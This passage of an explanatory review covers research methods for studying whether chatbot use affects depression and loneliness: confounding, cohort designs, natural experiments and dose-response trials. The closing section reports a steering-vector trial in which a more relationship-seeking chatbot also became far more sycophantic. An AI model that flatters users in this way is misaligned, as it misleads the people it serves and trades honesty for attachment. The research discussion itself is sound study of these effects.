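A frequency score counts translating an article and having AI write an essay equally, although translation is associated with less depression and essay writing with more. These associations don't show that translation protects against depression. Students who are already struggling may be more likely to have AI write their essays, and the 13% who never look anything up with AI may be less engaged with their studies.

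The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. Cao and colleagues asked only how often students used AI for study or work, and Perlis and colleagues found no clear association with those uses either. The Chinese students also averaged 4.27 on a five-point frequency scale, so most were near the top. With few light users to compare with heavy ones, any association would be harder to detect.

Cao and colleagues suggest another reason why frequency of use was not associated with depressive symptoms. Students who used AI more often felt more competent with it, and those who felt competent had fewer symptoms. But frequent users were also more likely to agree with the statement "When I cannot use AI, I feel anxious", and students who agreed had more symptoms, so the associations roughly cancelled out. This explanation is plausible, but someone who is anxious about most things will probably agree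 with the statement too. The statement had the strongest association with depression in the study, and some of that association may come from measuring the same distress twice.

In the United States, Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed 952 people aged 18 to 25. They used a screening questionnaire to identify those with an elevated risk of psychosis, which was 28% of the sample. (A high score is a reason for a proper assessment, and most people who get one are not psychotic.)

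The association between AI use and risk depended on how the researchers measured use. People who had used AI scored about the same on the questionnaire as people who never had. Among those who had used it, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group did so several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group. The elevated-risk group was also about twice as likely to start six or more conversations a day, but typical session length did not clearly differ between the groups. A researcher who measured only whether people had ever used AI, or only how long their sessions typically lasted, would have missed the association.

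The groups also differed in what they used AI for. Almost half of the elevated-risk users (46.5%) thought of an AI system as a therapist, compared with 22.0% of the others. A quarter (25.3%) agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6.1% of the others. Comparing people who use AI several times a day with people who use it weekly therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of use. The heavy users include more people who were perhaps already vulnerable, and they may be having quite different conversations.

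Frequency is still worth recording in a cohort study because it is easy to collect and covers every service. But the study should also count how often people use AI for each purpose, since Cao and colleagues' yes-or-no answers don't distinguish a student who once asked a chatbot for comfort from one who does so every night.

### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Perlis and colleagues could not adjust for things they had not measured, such as earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Researchers can at least calculate how strong such a confounder would need to be to produce the whole association. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a number for this purpose called the E-value. It is the minimum relative risk that would have to link the confounder to both the exposure and the outcome, beyond everything the researchers had already adjusted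 for:

*E* = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

RR is the relative risk. Perlis and colleagues reported an odds ratio, which exaggerates the relative risk when an outcome is common. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio if at least 15% of people have the outcome. The square root of 1.29 is about 1.14, which gives

*E* = 1.14 + √(1.14 × 0.14) ≈ 1.5

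A confounder could explain the association if it made people 1.5 times as likely to use AI daily and 1.5 times as likely to be depressed (an E-value of 1.5). At the lower end of the margin of error, the E-value is only about 1.35.

The square root is a rough conversion. VanderWeele (2020), in *Optimal approximate conversions of odds ratios and hazard ratios to risk ratios*, showed that it works best when the outcome's probability is known only to lie in some range centred on 50%. Here the risk among less frequent users is known to be 25.9%. Multiplying their odds by 1.29 and converting back to a risk gives 31.1%, which is a relative risk of 1.20 and an E-value of about 1.7. With either conversion, the confounder would not need to be very strong.

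An earlier diagnosis of depression could be a strong enough confounder. Suppose that people with such a diagnosis are four times as likely to be depressed now, and that 20% of less frequent users have one. If 27.5% of daily users had one, that difference alone would produce a relative risk of 1.14. Job loss could also be a confounder, because it makes people miserable and gives them time and a reason to use AI, such as writing job applications. The survey recorded household income, but the analysis did not adjust for employment. Loneliness, chronic pain, insomnia and a recent divorce are other possible confounders, and several weak ones could together have the same effect as a strong one.

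Psychosis risk is linked to AI use strongly enough that it could help explain the association between AI use and depressive symptoms. In Buck and Maheux's survey, people at elevated risk were 2.2 times as likely to use AI several times a day. They probably also have more depressive symptoms, but Buck and Maheux did not report a measure of depression. The participants were aged 18 to 25, close to the age group in which Perlis and colleagues found no clear association, so psychosis risk may not explain much of the result in older adults.

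A low E-value does not show that confounding produced the association. Unmeasured differences can also hide harm. If healthier people are more likely to take up AI, for instance, the survey would underestimate any harm AI does to its users.

### How many cases would daily use account for?

Suppose for a moment that the association is entirely causal. The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases that would then disappear if nobody were exposed. It depends on the relative risk and on *p*, the share of people exposed:

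fraction = *p* × (RR − 1) ÷ (1 + *p* × (RR − 1))

With 10.3% of adults using AI daily and a relative risk of 1.14, about 1.4% of people with at least moderate depression would not have it if everyone used AI less than daily. Among a million adults like those in the survey, 265,000 have at least moderate depression, so 1.4% is about 3,700 people. A relative risk of 1.20 gives 2.0%, or about 5,300 people.

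The fraction is small partly because few people used AI every day in spring 2025. If half of all adults did so and the relative risk stayed at 1.14, the fraction would be about 6%. The relative risk could well change, though, because people who start using AI later may use it differently. The fraction is also based on a count of cases, so it leaves out changes that don't move anyone across the cutoff.

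The 1.4% is an estimate of harm only if the association is causal. If depression leads people to use AI and AI gives some of them relief, the true figure could be negative, because there would be more depression without AI.

### The argument over screen time

Daily AI use accounts for only about 0.25% of the variation in the depression scores that Perlis and colleagues recorded. Psychologists have spent years arguing about an association of roughly this size between digital technology use and adolescents' wellbeing. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, in an analysis Orben describes in *Improving Transparency*.

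Earlier studies had disagreed, sometimes about the same data, because researchers had to make so many choices. They could measure wellbeing with one question or twenty, count television as screen time or leave it out, and adjust for family background or not. Orben and Przybylski used a method called specification-curve analysis, which works in four steps:

1. List every defensible way of measuring and analysing the association. Each combination of choices is a "specification".
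2. Run all of them, or a large sample if there are too many.
3. Sort the results by size, find the median, and see which choices move it.
4. Remove the association from the data artificially, repeat the whole analysis on hundreds of random samples, and check whether the real results stand out.

They applied this to three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. The British survey alone allowed 603,979,752 specifications, of which they ran 20,004. The median associations in the three surveys were −0.035, −0.005 and −0.032, meaning that wellbeing was between 0.005 and 0.035 SD lower for each additional SD of technology use. All three were larger than chance would produce.

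The British results show how much the choices mattered.

| Choice | Median association |
|---|---|
| No adjustment for other factors | −0.068 |
| Adjustment for family, health and school factors | −0.005 |
| Adolescents rate their own wellbeing | −0.046 |
| Caregivers rate it | About 0 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
| Computer games only | +0.013 |

The difference between adolescents' and caregivers' ratings is a reason to be cautious about surveys on AI. In all three surveys described above, the same person reported both AI use and symptoms, so a low mood could have affected both answers.

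To judge whether the association between technology use and low wellbeing mattered, Orben and Przybylski compared it with others in the same surveys. In one American survey, low wellbeing was linked more than four times as strongly to being bullied as to technology use, and nearly as strongly to eating potatoes. In the British survey, it was linked more strongly to wearing glasses than to technology use. They concluded that the effects were probably too small to justify a change in policy.

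Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and others objected to Orben and Przybylski's analysis in *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020). Haidt (2023) explains in *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* that they thought six of its choices, each defensible alone, had together hidden a larger association. For example, the analysis combined social media with television, and girls with boys. When Haidt, Twenge and two colleagues reran it for girls and social media only, they found associations equivalent to a correlation of about 0.20, compared with less than 0.05 in the original. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020) also argued in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* that a linear correlation hides curved relationships. In the data they replotted, heavy users of social media were twice as likely to be depressed as light users.

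Some of the adjustments are also open to question. Orben and Przybylski adjusted for adolescents' attitudes to school and closeness to their parents. If social media makes a girl dislike school and argue with her parents, adjusting for these factors would remove part of the harm from the estimate. But leaving them out would exaggerate the harm if she uses social media because she is unhappy at school. A specification curve includes both results, but researchers can't determine from it which is right.

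Haidt argues that a correlation of 0.15 to 0.20 is large for a health effect, and points out that the correlation between childhood lead exposure and adult IQ is only about 0.11. The comparison shows that a small correlation can matter, but only when other evidence suggests that it is causal, as it does for lead. Odgers (2024), a sceptic, says that where studies find associations over time, they suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more or differently.

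The potato comparison is more useful as evidence about causation than about importance. Few people think that eating potatoes makes teenagers unhappy, so an association of that size probably comes from confounding, and a similar one for technology could too. Researchers who survey AI users could also ask about habits that are unlikely to affect mood, such as using a spreadsheet or an online map. If daily spreadsheet users also had 1.29 times the odds of depression, the result for AI would be much less worrying.

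Researchers could also agree on their specifications before collecting the data, including which groups to analyse separately. Haidt and his colleagues had reason to analyse girls separately because other studies had found stronger associations among them. Perlis and colleagues' result for people aged 45 to 64 does not yet have similar support from other studies, so it needs repeating.

Haidt also argues that comparing social media users with non-users will underestimate the harm, because social media can make non-users unhappy too. Better analysis of the same surveys would not correct this. He gives the example of a 12-year-old girl who quits social media in 2015, when all her friends are on it, and who may end up more isolated than before. The same could happen with AI. If a teenager's friends start taking their troubles to chatbots, they may confide in her less, and she may become lonelier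 without using one herself. A survey would count her as unexposed, and her loneliness would make chatbot users look better off by comparison.

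## Following the same users over months and years

In a cohort study, researchers ask the same people the same questions several times, so they can check whether a rise in AI use came before or after a rise in loneliness. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports some evidence for both orders among more than 2,000 adults followed for twelve months.

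### Loneliness and chatbots over one year

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that surveyed participants up to four times, four months apart. They lived in the United Kingdom (50%), the United States (28%), Canada (14%) and Australia (8%). Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots socially since the last one, for instance to get advice on a life decision or for company. Between 26% and 30% had done so at any given time.

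Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. They asked people a single question about how emotionally isolated they had felt over the past four months, and used a broader scale to measure how socially connected they were. Their analysis was cross-lagged, which means it predicts a person's loneliness at one survey from her chatbot use at the previous survey, after allowing for how lonely she already was. This type of analysis also predicts her chatbot use from her earlier loneliness.

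| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader scale) | Yes | No clear association |

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn attributes the disagreement to how easily each measure changes. Feelings of isolation come and go, but a sense of being connected to other people is more like a stable self-image, which she would not expect a chatbot to reshape. This is plausible, but chronic harm should eventually affect the stable measure too, so the study has not yet found the kind of harm that would matter most here. A year may be too short for that effect to appear.

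The disagreement could also be chance. Folk and Dunn ran four tests, using two measures in two directions, and they urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. A scale with several questions usually contains less random error than a single question, so it should have been better at finding an effect of the same size. On the other hand, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a randomised experiment by Fréget, Reshef and Senik, found that a month of personal conversations with AI made people lonelier, which is the same direction as the effect Folk and Dunn found. Neither of Folk and Dunn's measures showed people becoming less lonely as they used chatbots more.

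Confounding can still bias a cross-lagged analysis if something that affects both chatbot use and loneliness changes between surveys. Folk and Dunn therefore asked about major life events, such as moving house or becoming a parent. Breakups tended to precede a drop in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they probably do not explain the results. The slow onset of depression might explain them, because it could make someone withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot more.

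The time between surveys also affects what a study can detect. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) covers 753 Finnish adults who answered six surveys. When a person's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual, and the analysis suggested influence in both directions. But neither predicted the other six or twelve months later. If a chatbot makes someone lonelier for three weeks at a time, surveys four months apart will mostly miss it. Weekly surveys would catch it, but people get tired of answering them.

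### Cohorts with other users

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing at the end. Each additional standard deviation of intensity was associated with wellbeing 0.03 standard deviations lower, with a margin of error from roughly 0.12 lower to 0.06 higher.

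Zhang and colleagues did find an indirect association. Heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and those who were heavy users then had lower wellbeing, even after allowing for their wellbeing at the start. But the second link compares use and wellbeing measured in the same questionnaire, so it is open to reverse causation, much as a one-off survey is. Someone whose life went wrong in month eight may have turned to Character.AI in month nine. The indirect association was also very small, at about 0.03 SD.

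They think chatbots lower wellbeing by displacing time with other people. Heavier users did spend less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. But the team measured in-person time only in the second survey, so the data do not show whether heavy chatbot use or little in-person time came first. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have stronger evidence of displacement in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, because they chose at random who would give up AI.

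The Character.AI cohort also shows that a measure of exposure can go out of date within a year. Of the 331 people still using chatbots at the end, 173 had described them in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 did so a year later. A study that recorded purpose only once would have misclassified some of these people for much of the year.

The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students in China three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third, with each standard deviation of support associated with a score about 0.9 points lower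 on an eight-question loneliness scale. But feeling supported by chatbots also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness and so may have offset part of the benefit. Neither dependence nor perceived support measures how much someone uses AI, and two students who each spend an hour with a chatbot could score very differently on both.

So the cohorts agree better that distress leads people to AI than that AI leads them to distress.

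Workers would make a useful cohort because employers often decide who gets an AI tool. If an insurer gives one office an assistant in March and another in September, a claims handler's stress has little influence on when she starts using it. Researchers would have to record her own use separately from how exposed her occupation is to AI. A translator who refuses to use AI may still grow anxious from ambient exposure, because his clients now pay less.

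### When loneliness is both cause and effect

Cross-lagged analysis can estimate what happens over one four-month step. The effect of cumulative exposure is harder to estimate because exposure and loneliness can affect each other. For example, a lonely man might start talking to a chatbot in February. The chatbot changes how lonely he is by June, and his loneliness then influences whether he keeps using it. Ordinary regression cannot handle this feedback, because researchers need to adjust for his loneliness in June as a confounder of his later use, but doing so also removes part of the effect of his earlier use.

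In a hypothetical cohort of 800 people, a coin toss decides who uses a companion chatbot for the first six months. By midyear, 200 of the 400 users are lonely, compared with 100 of the 400 non-users. People then choose for themselves whether to use it, and three-quarters of the lonely people do, compared with a quarter of the others. At the end of the year, everyone who was lonely at midyear scores 14 on a depression scale and everyone else scores 10, whether or not they used the chatbot in the second half of the year.

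If all 800 had used the chatbot all year, half would have been lonely and the average score would have been 12. If nobody had used it, a quarter would have been lonely and the average would have been 11. The true effect of a year's use is therefore one point.

The 200 people who used the chatbot all year had an average score of 13.0, compared with 10.4 for the 250 who never used it. This 2.6-point difference overstates the chatbot's effect because lonely people were more likely to keep using it. Adjusting for midyear loneliness reduces the difference to zero, since lonely users and lonely non-users both score 14. That estimate is also wrong, because the adjustment removes the loneliness that the chatbot caused.

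Inverse-probability weighting solves this by changing how much each person counts. Researchers estimate how likely each person was to use AI as she did in the second half, given how lonely she was, and weight her by one divided by that probability.

| Use over the year | Lonely at midyear | People | Probability of their choice | Weight | Weighted people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Yes | 150 | 75% | 1.33 | 200 | 14 |
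| Throughout | No | 50 | 25% | 4 | 200 | 10 |
| Never | Yes | 25 | 25% | 4 | 100 | 14 |
| Never | No | 225 | 75% | 1.33 | 300 | 10 |

The 25 lonely people who did not use the chatbot now also represent the 75 lonely people who did. In the weighted data, half of the users and a quarter of the non-users are lonely, the same shares as at midyear before anyone had chosen. Users average 12 and non-users 11, which recovers the true difference of one point. If the chatbot had made people less lonely in the first half, adjustment would have hidden that benefit in the same way, and weighting would have recovered it.

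A model of the outcome that researchers fit to such weighted data is a marginal structural model. *Risk of depression after new-onset dementia or cognitive impairment* used one to follow older adults, with a second set of weights to compensate for people who dropped out. When there are many surveys, each person's weight is a product with one factor per survey, as in the formula in *Combining artificial neural networks and a marginal structural model*. For a chatbot cohort, each factor would be:

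P(current use, given past use and starting characteristics) ÷ P(current use, given those and loneliness so far)

The top line keeps the weights from becoming extreme. In the example above, it would reduce the weights of 4 to 2 for users and 2.5 for non-users without changing the averages.

The method adjusts only for confounders that researchers have measured, and it requires that every situation include both people who use chatbots and people who don't. If only 2 of 100 lonely people stay off chatbots, each of them counts as 50 people, and one unusual person can swing the result. Non-users could easily become that rare as chatbots are built into everyone's phone.

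### A target trial of teenagers

Many errors in cohort studies come from vague questions. "Does chatbot use cause depression?" does not specify how much use, starting when, or compared with what. Researchers can make the question precise by first describing a target trial, the randomised experiment they would run if they could, and then imitating it as closely as possible with observational data.

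Parikh and colleagues propose a cohort of adolescents and specify the age range, outcome, main confounders and twelve-month period. The table completes the design by adding strategies, a starting date and two more eligibility conditions, so that everyone begins without the exposure or the outcome.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Aged 13–17, no earlier diagnosis of depression, a score below 11 on the PHQ-A (the adolescent version of the PHQ-9), and no regular chatbot use so far |
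| Strategies to compare | For 12 months: no chatbot use, under an hour a day, or an hour or more a day |
| Start of follow-up | Two weeks after a teenager begins regular use, or the same date for eligible non-users |
| Outcome | A first depressive episode: a PHQ-A score of 11 or more, or a clinical diagnosis |
| Confounders | Mental health, family income and education, social media use and friendships, measured at the start and again every three months |
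| Measuring use | Self-report and automatic logs of app use |

The starting date keeps researchers from misclassifying teenagers who quit. If researchers wait until the end of the year and label as "heavy users" only those who kept up heavy use for twelve months, a girl who became depressed in her third month and then quit will count as a light user, and the heavy group will look healthier than it was. Researchers should instead assign her to a strategy by her use in the first two weeks, follow her from then on, and stop counting her when she departs from it. Weighting then gives more influence to similar teenagers who stayed with the strategy.

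A study that recorded chatbot use only at enrolment would keep counting many new users as unexposed. The share of young people who use chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to one in five in a single year, according to RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026). Even if nobody stopped, at least one non-user in twelve started within that year.

This design could show that chatbots prevent depression if users had fewer new cases than non-users. Its eligibility rules exclude teenagers who are already depressed, so testing whether chatbots help them would require a separate cohort, with change in symptoms as the outcome.

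Researchers have emulated a simpler trial with surveys of American adults from June 2024 to January 2025. They compared people who used generative AI several times a week or more with people who used it less, weighting them to make the groups comparable. At follow-up, the frequent users' PHQ-9 scores had changed by 0.18 points less, with a margin of error from 0.94 less to 0.59 more. This is encouraging because Perlis and colleagues found scores about one point higher among daily users than among non-users. But only 3,109 of the 19,099 people who took the first survey returned, and a true difference of 0.05 SD, about a third of a point, is well within the margin of error. The frequent users had also started using AI before the study began, so the comparison would have treated any earlier harm to their mood as part of their starting point.

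### People who have already quit

The people easiest to recruit for a study of chatbots are current users, a group that excludes anyone who has already quit. Suppose 1,000 people try a companion app and 100 of them become much lonelier in the first two months. Of those 100, 80 quit, and so do 180 of the other 900. A researcher who arrives in the third month finds 740 users, of whom 20 (2.7%) became much lonelier, compared with 10% of everyone who tried the app.

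A study that recruits existing users misses people who have already quit. Epidemiologists call this established-user bias, or prevalent-user bias. It can hide benefits as well as harms. For example, the study would miss someone who used a chatbot to get through a divorce and then felt well enough to delete it.

Zhang and colleagues accepted only people who had used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three of its characters. Half had used it for more than a year. The study therefore does not cover what happened to most of these people in their first weeks, or to anyone who quit before recruitment.

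Dropout after recruitment has a similar effect. Only 37% of the Character.AI cohort answered the second survey, mostly because people had left Prolific, where they had been recruited. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each additional SD of interaction intensity and 27% lower for each additional SD of wellbeing. If those who dropped out were disproportionately heavy users who were doing fine, the remaining heavy users would be less happy on average than heavy users in general. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model of who returned, though such a model depends on assumptions about those who didn't. They handled quitting better than dropout. The main analysis included the 108 people who returned but had stopped using chatbots, with their use set to zero, and the results were similar without them.

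A panel of workers can miss harm in the same way if it follows jobs instead of people. A copywriter who loses her job to AI drops out of the company's staff survey, while her colleagues who work well with it stay in.

The remedy is to enrol people when they start using AI. Few adults are now entirely new to chatbots, but researchers could still recruit adults who are new to a particular kind of use, such as companion apps, and could recruit from each year's new group of 13-year-olds.

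### Comparisons that should find nothing

A negative control is a comparison in which AI should have no effect. If an association still appears, something else is probably causing it and may also be distorting the main result. Researchers can use an exposure that should be harmless or an outcome that AI could not have changed, such as loneliness in the six months before someone first used a chatbot. If future users were already getting lonelier than similar non-users, the later difference in loneliness cannot all be due to the chatbot.

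A good negative control must share the confounders of the real comparison. Hay fever would be a poor choice for a study of AI use and loneliness. AI use doesn't cause hay fever, but neither do the other things that make people lonely, so finding no association between AI use and hay fever wouldn't show that the loneliness result was free of confounding.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of Reddit posts, includes something close to a negative-control exposure, though it does not use the term. The researchers identified 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", meaning their companion on the chatbot app Replika. They collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. For comparison, they collected posts by about 13,000 users of forums on general chatbots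 such as ChatGPT, 13,000 users of forums on voice assistants such as Alexa, and 10,000 people who had not posted about AI assistants. Using Alexa for tasks such as setting a timer is unlikely to make anyone lonely, so a rise in lonely language among its users would suggest that people drawn to such devices were changing for other reasons.

Yuan and colleagues matched people on how much they posted, the words they used and how often they had expressed distress, then compared the changes over time. Replika users came to write more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. They also expressed more grief and wrote more about relationships with other people, which the team counts as mixed or possibly helpful.

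The comparison groups make it less likely that a general change on Reddit produced these results, but they do less to rule out reverse causation. A man whose wife has just died may start using Replika that month, and matching on his average mood over the previous year would not pair him with another recent widower. The starting date is also uncertain because it is the date of a user's first post in a Replika forum, which may come long after their first conversation with the chatbot. People who write "my Replika" are probably more attached to it than most users. A forum for owners of companion chatbots also gives people a place to write about being lonely, so they could write about loneliness more often without feeling lonelier.

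### How many people a cohort needs

If 5% of people count as depressed, a shift of 0.05 SD in everyone's symptoms would raise that share to about 5.5%, or some 5,000 more people in every million. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, a study needs this many people in each:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With *d* = 0.05, *n* is 15.68 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,300.

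That assumes everyone returns for follow-up and is in the right group. If a tenth of each group belongs in the other because people misreport their use, the observed difference shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04.

| Situation | People to enrol in each group |
|---|---|
| Full follow-up, perfect measurement | 6,300 |
| A tenth of each group misclassified | 9,800 |
| Only 37% return, as in the Character.AI cohort | 16,900 |
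| Both | 26,400 |

Studies also need more people when the groups are unequal in size. If only a tenth of the cohort has the exposure, the comparison in the first row requires about 35,000 people in total instead of 12,500. Counting new cases of depression instead of comparing average scores requires even more. Detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% takes around 31,000 people per group, so Parikh and colleagues would do well to analyse the PHQ-A score as well as the diagnosis.

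Measuring each person more than once reduces the number of participants a study needs. When people's first and last scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score removes about half of the variation in the last, which roughly halves the required sample.

None of the companion cohorts comes near these numbers. A difference of 0.05 SD between two groups of equal size is equivalent to a correlation of 0.025. With 439 people, Zhang and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.13. With the 979 people who completed all four surveys, Folk and Dunn had the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.09 over a single gap between surveys, and could detect somewhat smaller effects by pooling all three gaps. When such studies detect no effect, small harms and small benefits both remain possible.

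A larger sample does not reduce confounding. A difference of 0.05 SD would have a low E-value, meaning that a weak unmeasured confounder could explain it. For effects this small, researchers would prefer that someone other than the user decide who is exposed.

### Bans, outages and changed models

In a natural experiment, an outside event, such as a government ban, a company's decision or a server outage, changes some people's exposure and leaves other people's alone. The standard analysis, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed. If loneliness fell by 1 point in a country that banned chatbots and by 0.4 points in its neighbour, researchers would attribute the remaining 0.6 points to the ban. This assumes that loneliness would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the ban.

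Italy's ban on ChatGPT meets one condition for a good natural experiment, because the reason for it was unrelated to the outcome. The authorities imposed it on 31 March 2023 over data privacy, not in response to rising loneliness. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the ban to study software developers, comparing those in Italy with French or Portuguese developers. It measures the effects of both losing ChatGPT and getting it back, which guards against coincidence because unrelated events would have to cause opposite changes at those two times. However, the ban lasted only about four weeks, too short to test for slow harm to mental health, and people could get around it with software that disguised their location.

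The assumption that the groups being compared would have followed similar trends without AI often fails. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) was designed to compare forums where people ask factual questions with forums where they seek support from people who have been through the same thing. The two kinds of forum were already diverging before ChatGPT existed, at nearly the rate the researchers hoped to attribute to ChatGPT. A before-and-after comparison alone could have made this earlier trend look like an effect of AI. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) had a better comparison, because Australia had followed similar trends to the United States, Britain and Canada before a petition website gave those three countries an AI writing tool. The tool changed how petitions were written but not how they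 fared, so a study that counted altered texts as the dose would have found plenty of exposure and no effect on the outcome.

When a company changes a model for everybody at once, there is no unexposed group. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the switch as a natural experiment in separating people from a model they had become attached to. Many users reacted as if they had lost a companion, which is evidence of attachment, but the study covers only the first 48 hours and so reveals little about whether anyone was better or worse off months later. After protests, OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. The people who missed it most could then pay to have it back, so exposure again depended on how users felt. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by comparing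 people according to their access on the day of the switch, whatever they did afterwards.

Removing a feature can also do harm. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened when Replika removed erotic role-play. Users felt that their companion's identity had ended, and they mourned it. Their distress doesn't show whether the companion had been good for them, because people can grieve for a relationship that was making them lonelier as well as for one that was helping. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to keep measuring until the grief had passed and compare these users with similar people who had never had the feature.

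The removal also complicates the Reddit study because it happened in February 2023, a month into the period from which Yuan and colleagues drew their Replika posts. Some people's "first" post may have been a complaint about the removal, and their sadness afterward may have come from losing part of Replika rather than from using it.

Outages are as good as random because they don't depend on how users are feeling. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) used unexpected ChatGPT outages to study whether the chatbot leads small investors to make the same trades. Some outages take down several AI services at once, which helps researchers because people can't simply switch to another chatbot. But because an outage lasts only hours, it can show what people do when they suddenly have to write an email or get through a bad evening without AI, not how years of relying on it have affected them.

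Character.AI's ban on teenagers is more promising for studying slow effects. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then it would limit these users to two hours of chat a day and gradually reduce the limit. The age cutoff provides a comparison group, because a user who turned 18 the week before the ban differs very little from one who turns 18 the week after, except that the younger one temporarily loses access to these chats. Researchers could compare teenagers on either side of the cutoff, ideally in the same school year, and check that the two groups were equally lonely before the ban.

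However, teenagers just below the cutoff regain access when they turn 18, so the cleanest comparison, between them and users who had just turned 18, doesn't last long. Those who were 15 lose access for years, but 18-year-olds are not closely comparable to them. The ban came with a month's notice, which gave teenagers time to move to another app, and some will have passed for adults despite the new age checks. Without records of what they used instead, a finding of no effect could mean either that losing companion chatbots makes no difference or that few teenagers lost access to one.

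## Randomised trials that vary the dose

Bans and outages change people's exposure outside researchers' control, usually between just two levels. In a randomised trial, researchers assign exposure at random, so the groups should start out about equally lonely, busy and depressed, and similar in traits nobody measured. If the trial includes several doses, researchers can also estimate the shape of the dose-response curve.

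### Four shapes of curve

In the formulas below, *E* is the effect, *d* is the dose, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. The numbers are invented, and the constants make every curve reach ten points of harm at a dose of 10.

| Shape | Formula | Dose 1 | Dose 5 | Dose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *E* = *b* × *d* | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Threshold | *E* = 0 up to *T*, then *b* × (*d* − *T*) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
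| Saturating | *E* = *M* × *d* ÷ (*d* + *h*) | 4 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Humped | *E* = *b* × *d* − *c* × *d*² | 3.7 | 12.5 | 10 |

A study of people at a dose of 10 could not distinguish these curves, but they predict very different harm to light users. If the curve is linear, a tenth of the dose does a tenth of the harm, and each unit of reduction helps equally. If there is a threshold (*T* is 5 here), light users are safe and gain nothing by cutting down.

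In the saturating curve, *M* is the most harm any dose can cause and *h* is the dose that causes half of it. The first unit causes 4 of the 10 points of harm, so light use matters a lot, while a heavy user who halves her dose avoids only 1.4 points. The curve for lead and IQ bends similarly.

The humped curve peaks at a dose of *b* ÷ 2*c* (6.7 here) and then falls, so someone who cuts down from 10 to 5 is 2.5 points worse off. The effect changes sign at *b* ÷ *c*. If *E* measures benefit instead of harm, that is the dose at which AI use starts to hurt. Parikh and colleagues think this pattern is likely.

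### One trait at five strengths

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a trial with enough doses to draw dose-response curves. The dose was how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, rather than an amount of time. The chatbot did this by joking, expressing emotion, claiming life experiences and gradually confiding in the user.

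They controlled the trait with a steering vector. As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The team trained the vector on nearly 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a formal one, until adding it made the model more likely to produce the warm reply and subtracting it made the formal reply more likely. The multiplier λ sets the strength and direction of the vector's effect. The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. At 0 the model behaves as it normally does, so 0 is the default dose, not an absence of exposure.

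Users can talk a model out of written instructions such as "be friendly", so Kirk and colleagues used steering instead, though instructions would have been simpler. In simulated chats where the user asked the model to change its manner, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model was also easy to sway, so they mainly compared the two positive settings with the two negative ones.

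In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations with the model at different settings. Their ratings of how relationship-seeking it was rose almost linearly with the setting, and they noticed little loss of coherence. But the model's score on a sycophancy test also rose, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. People given a more relationship-seeking chatbot therefore probably got more flattery too, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

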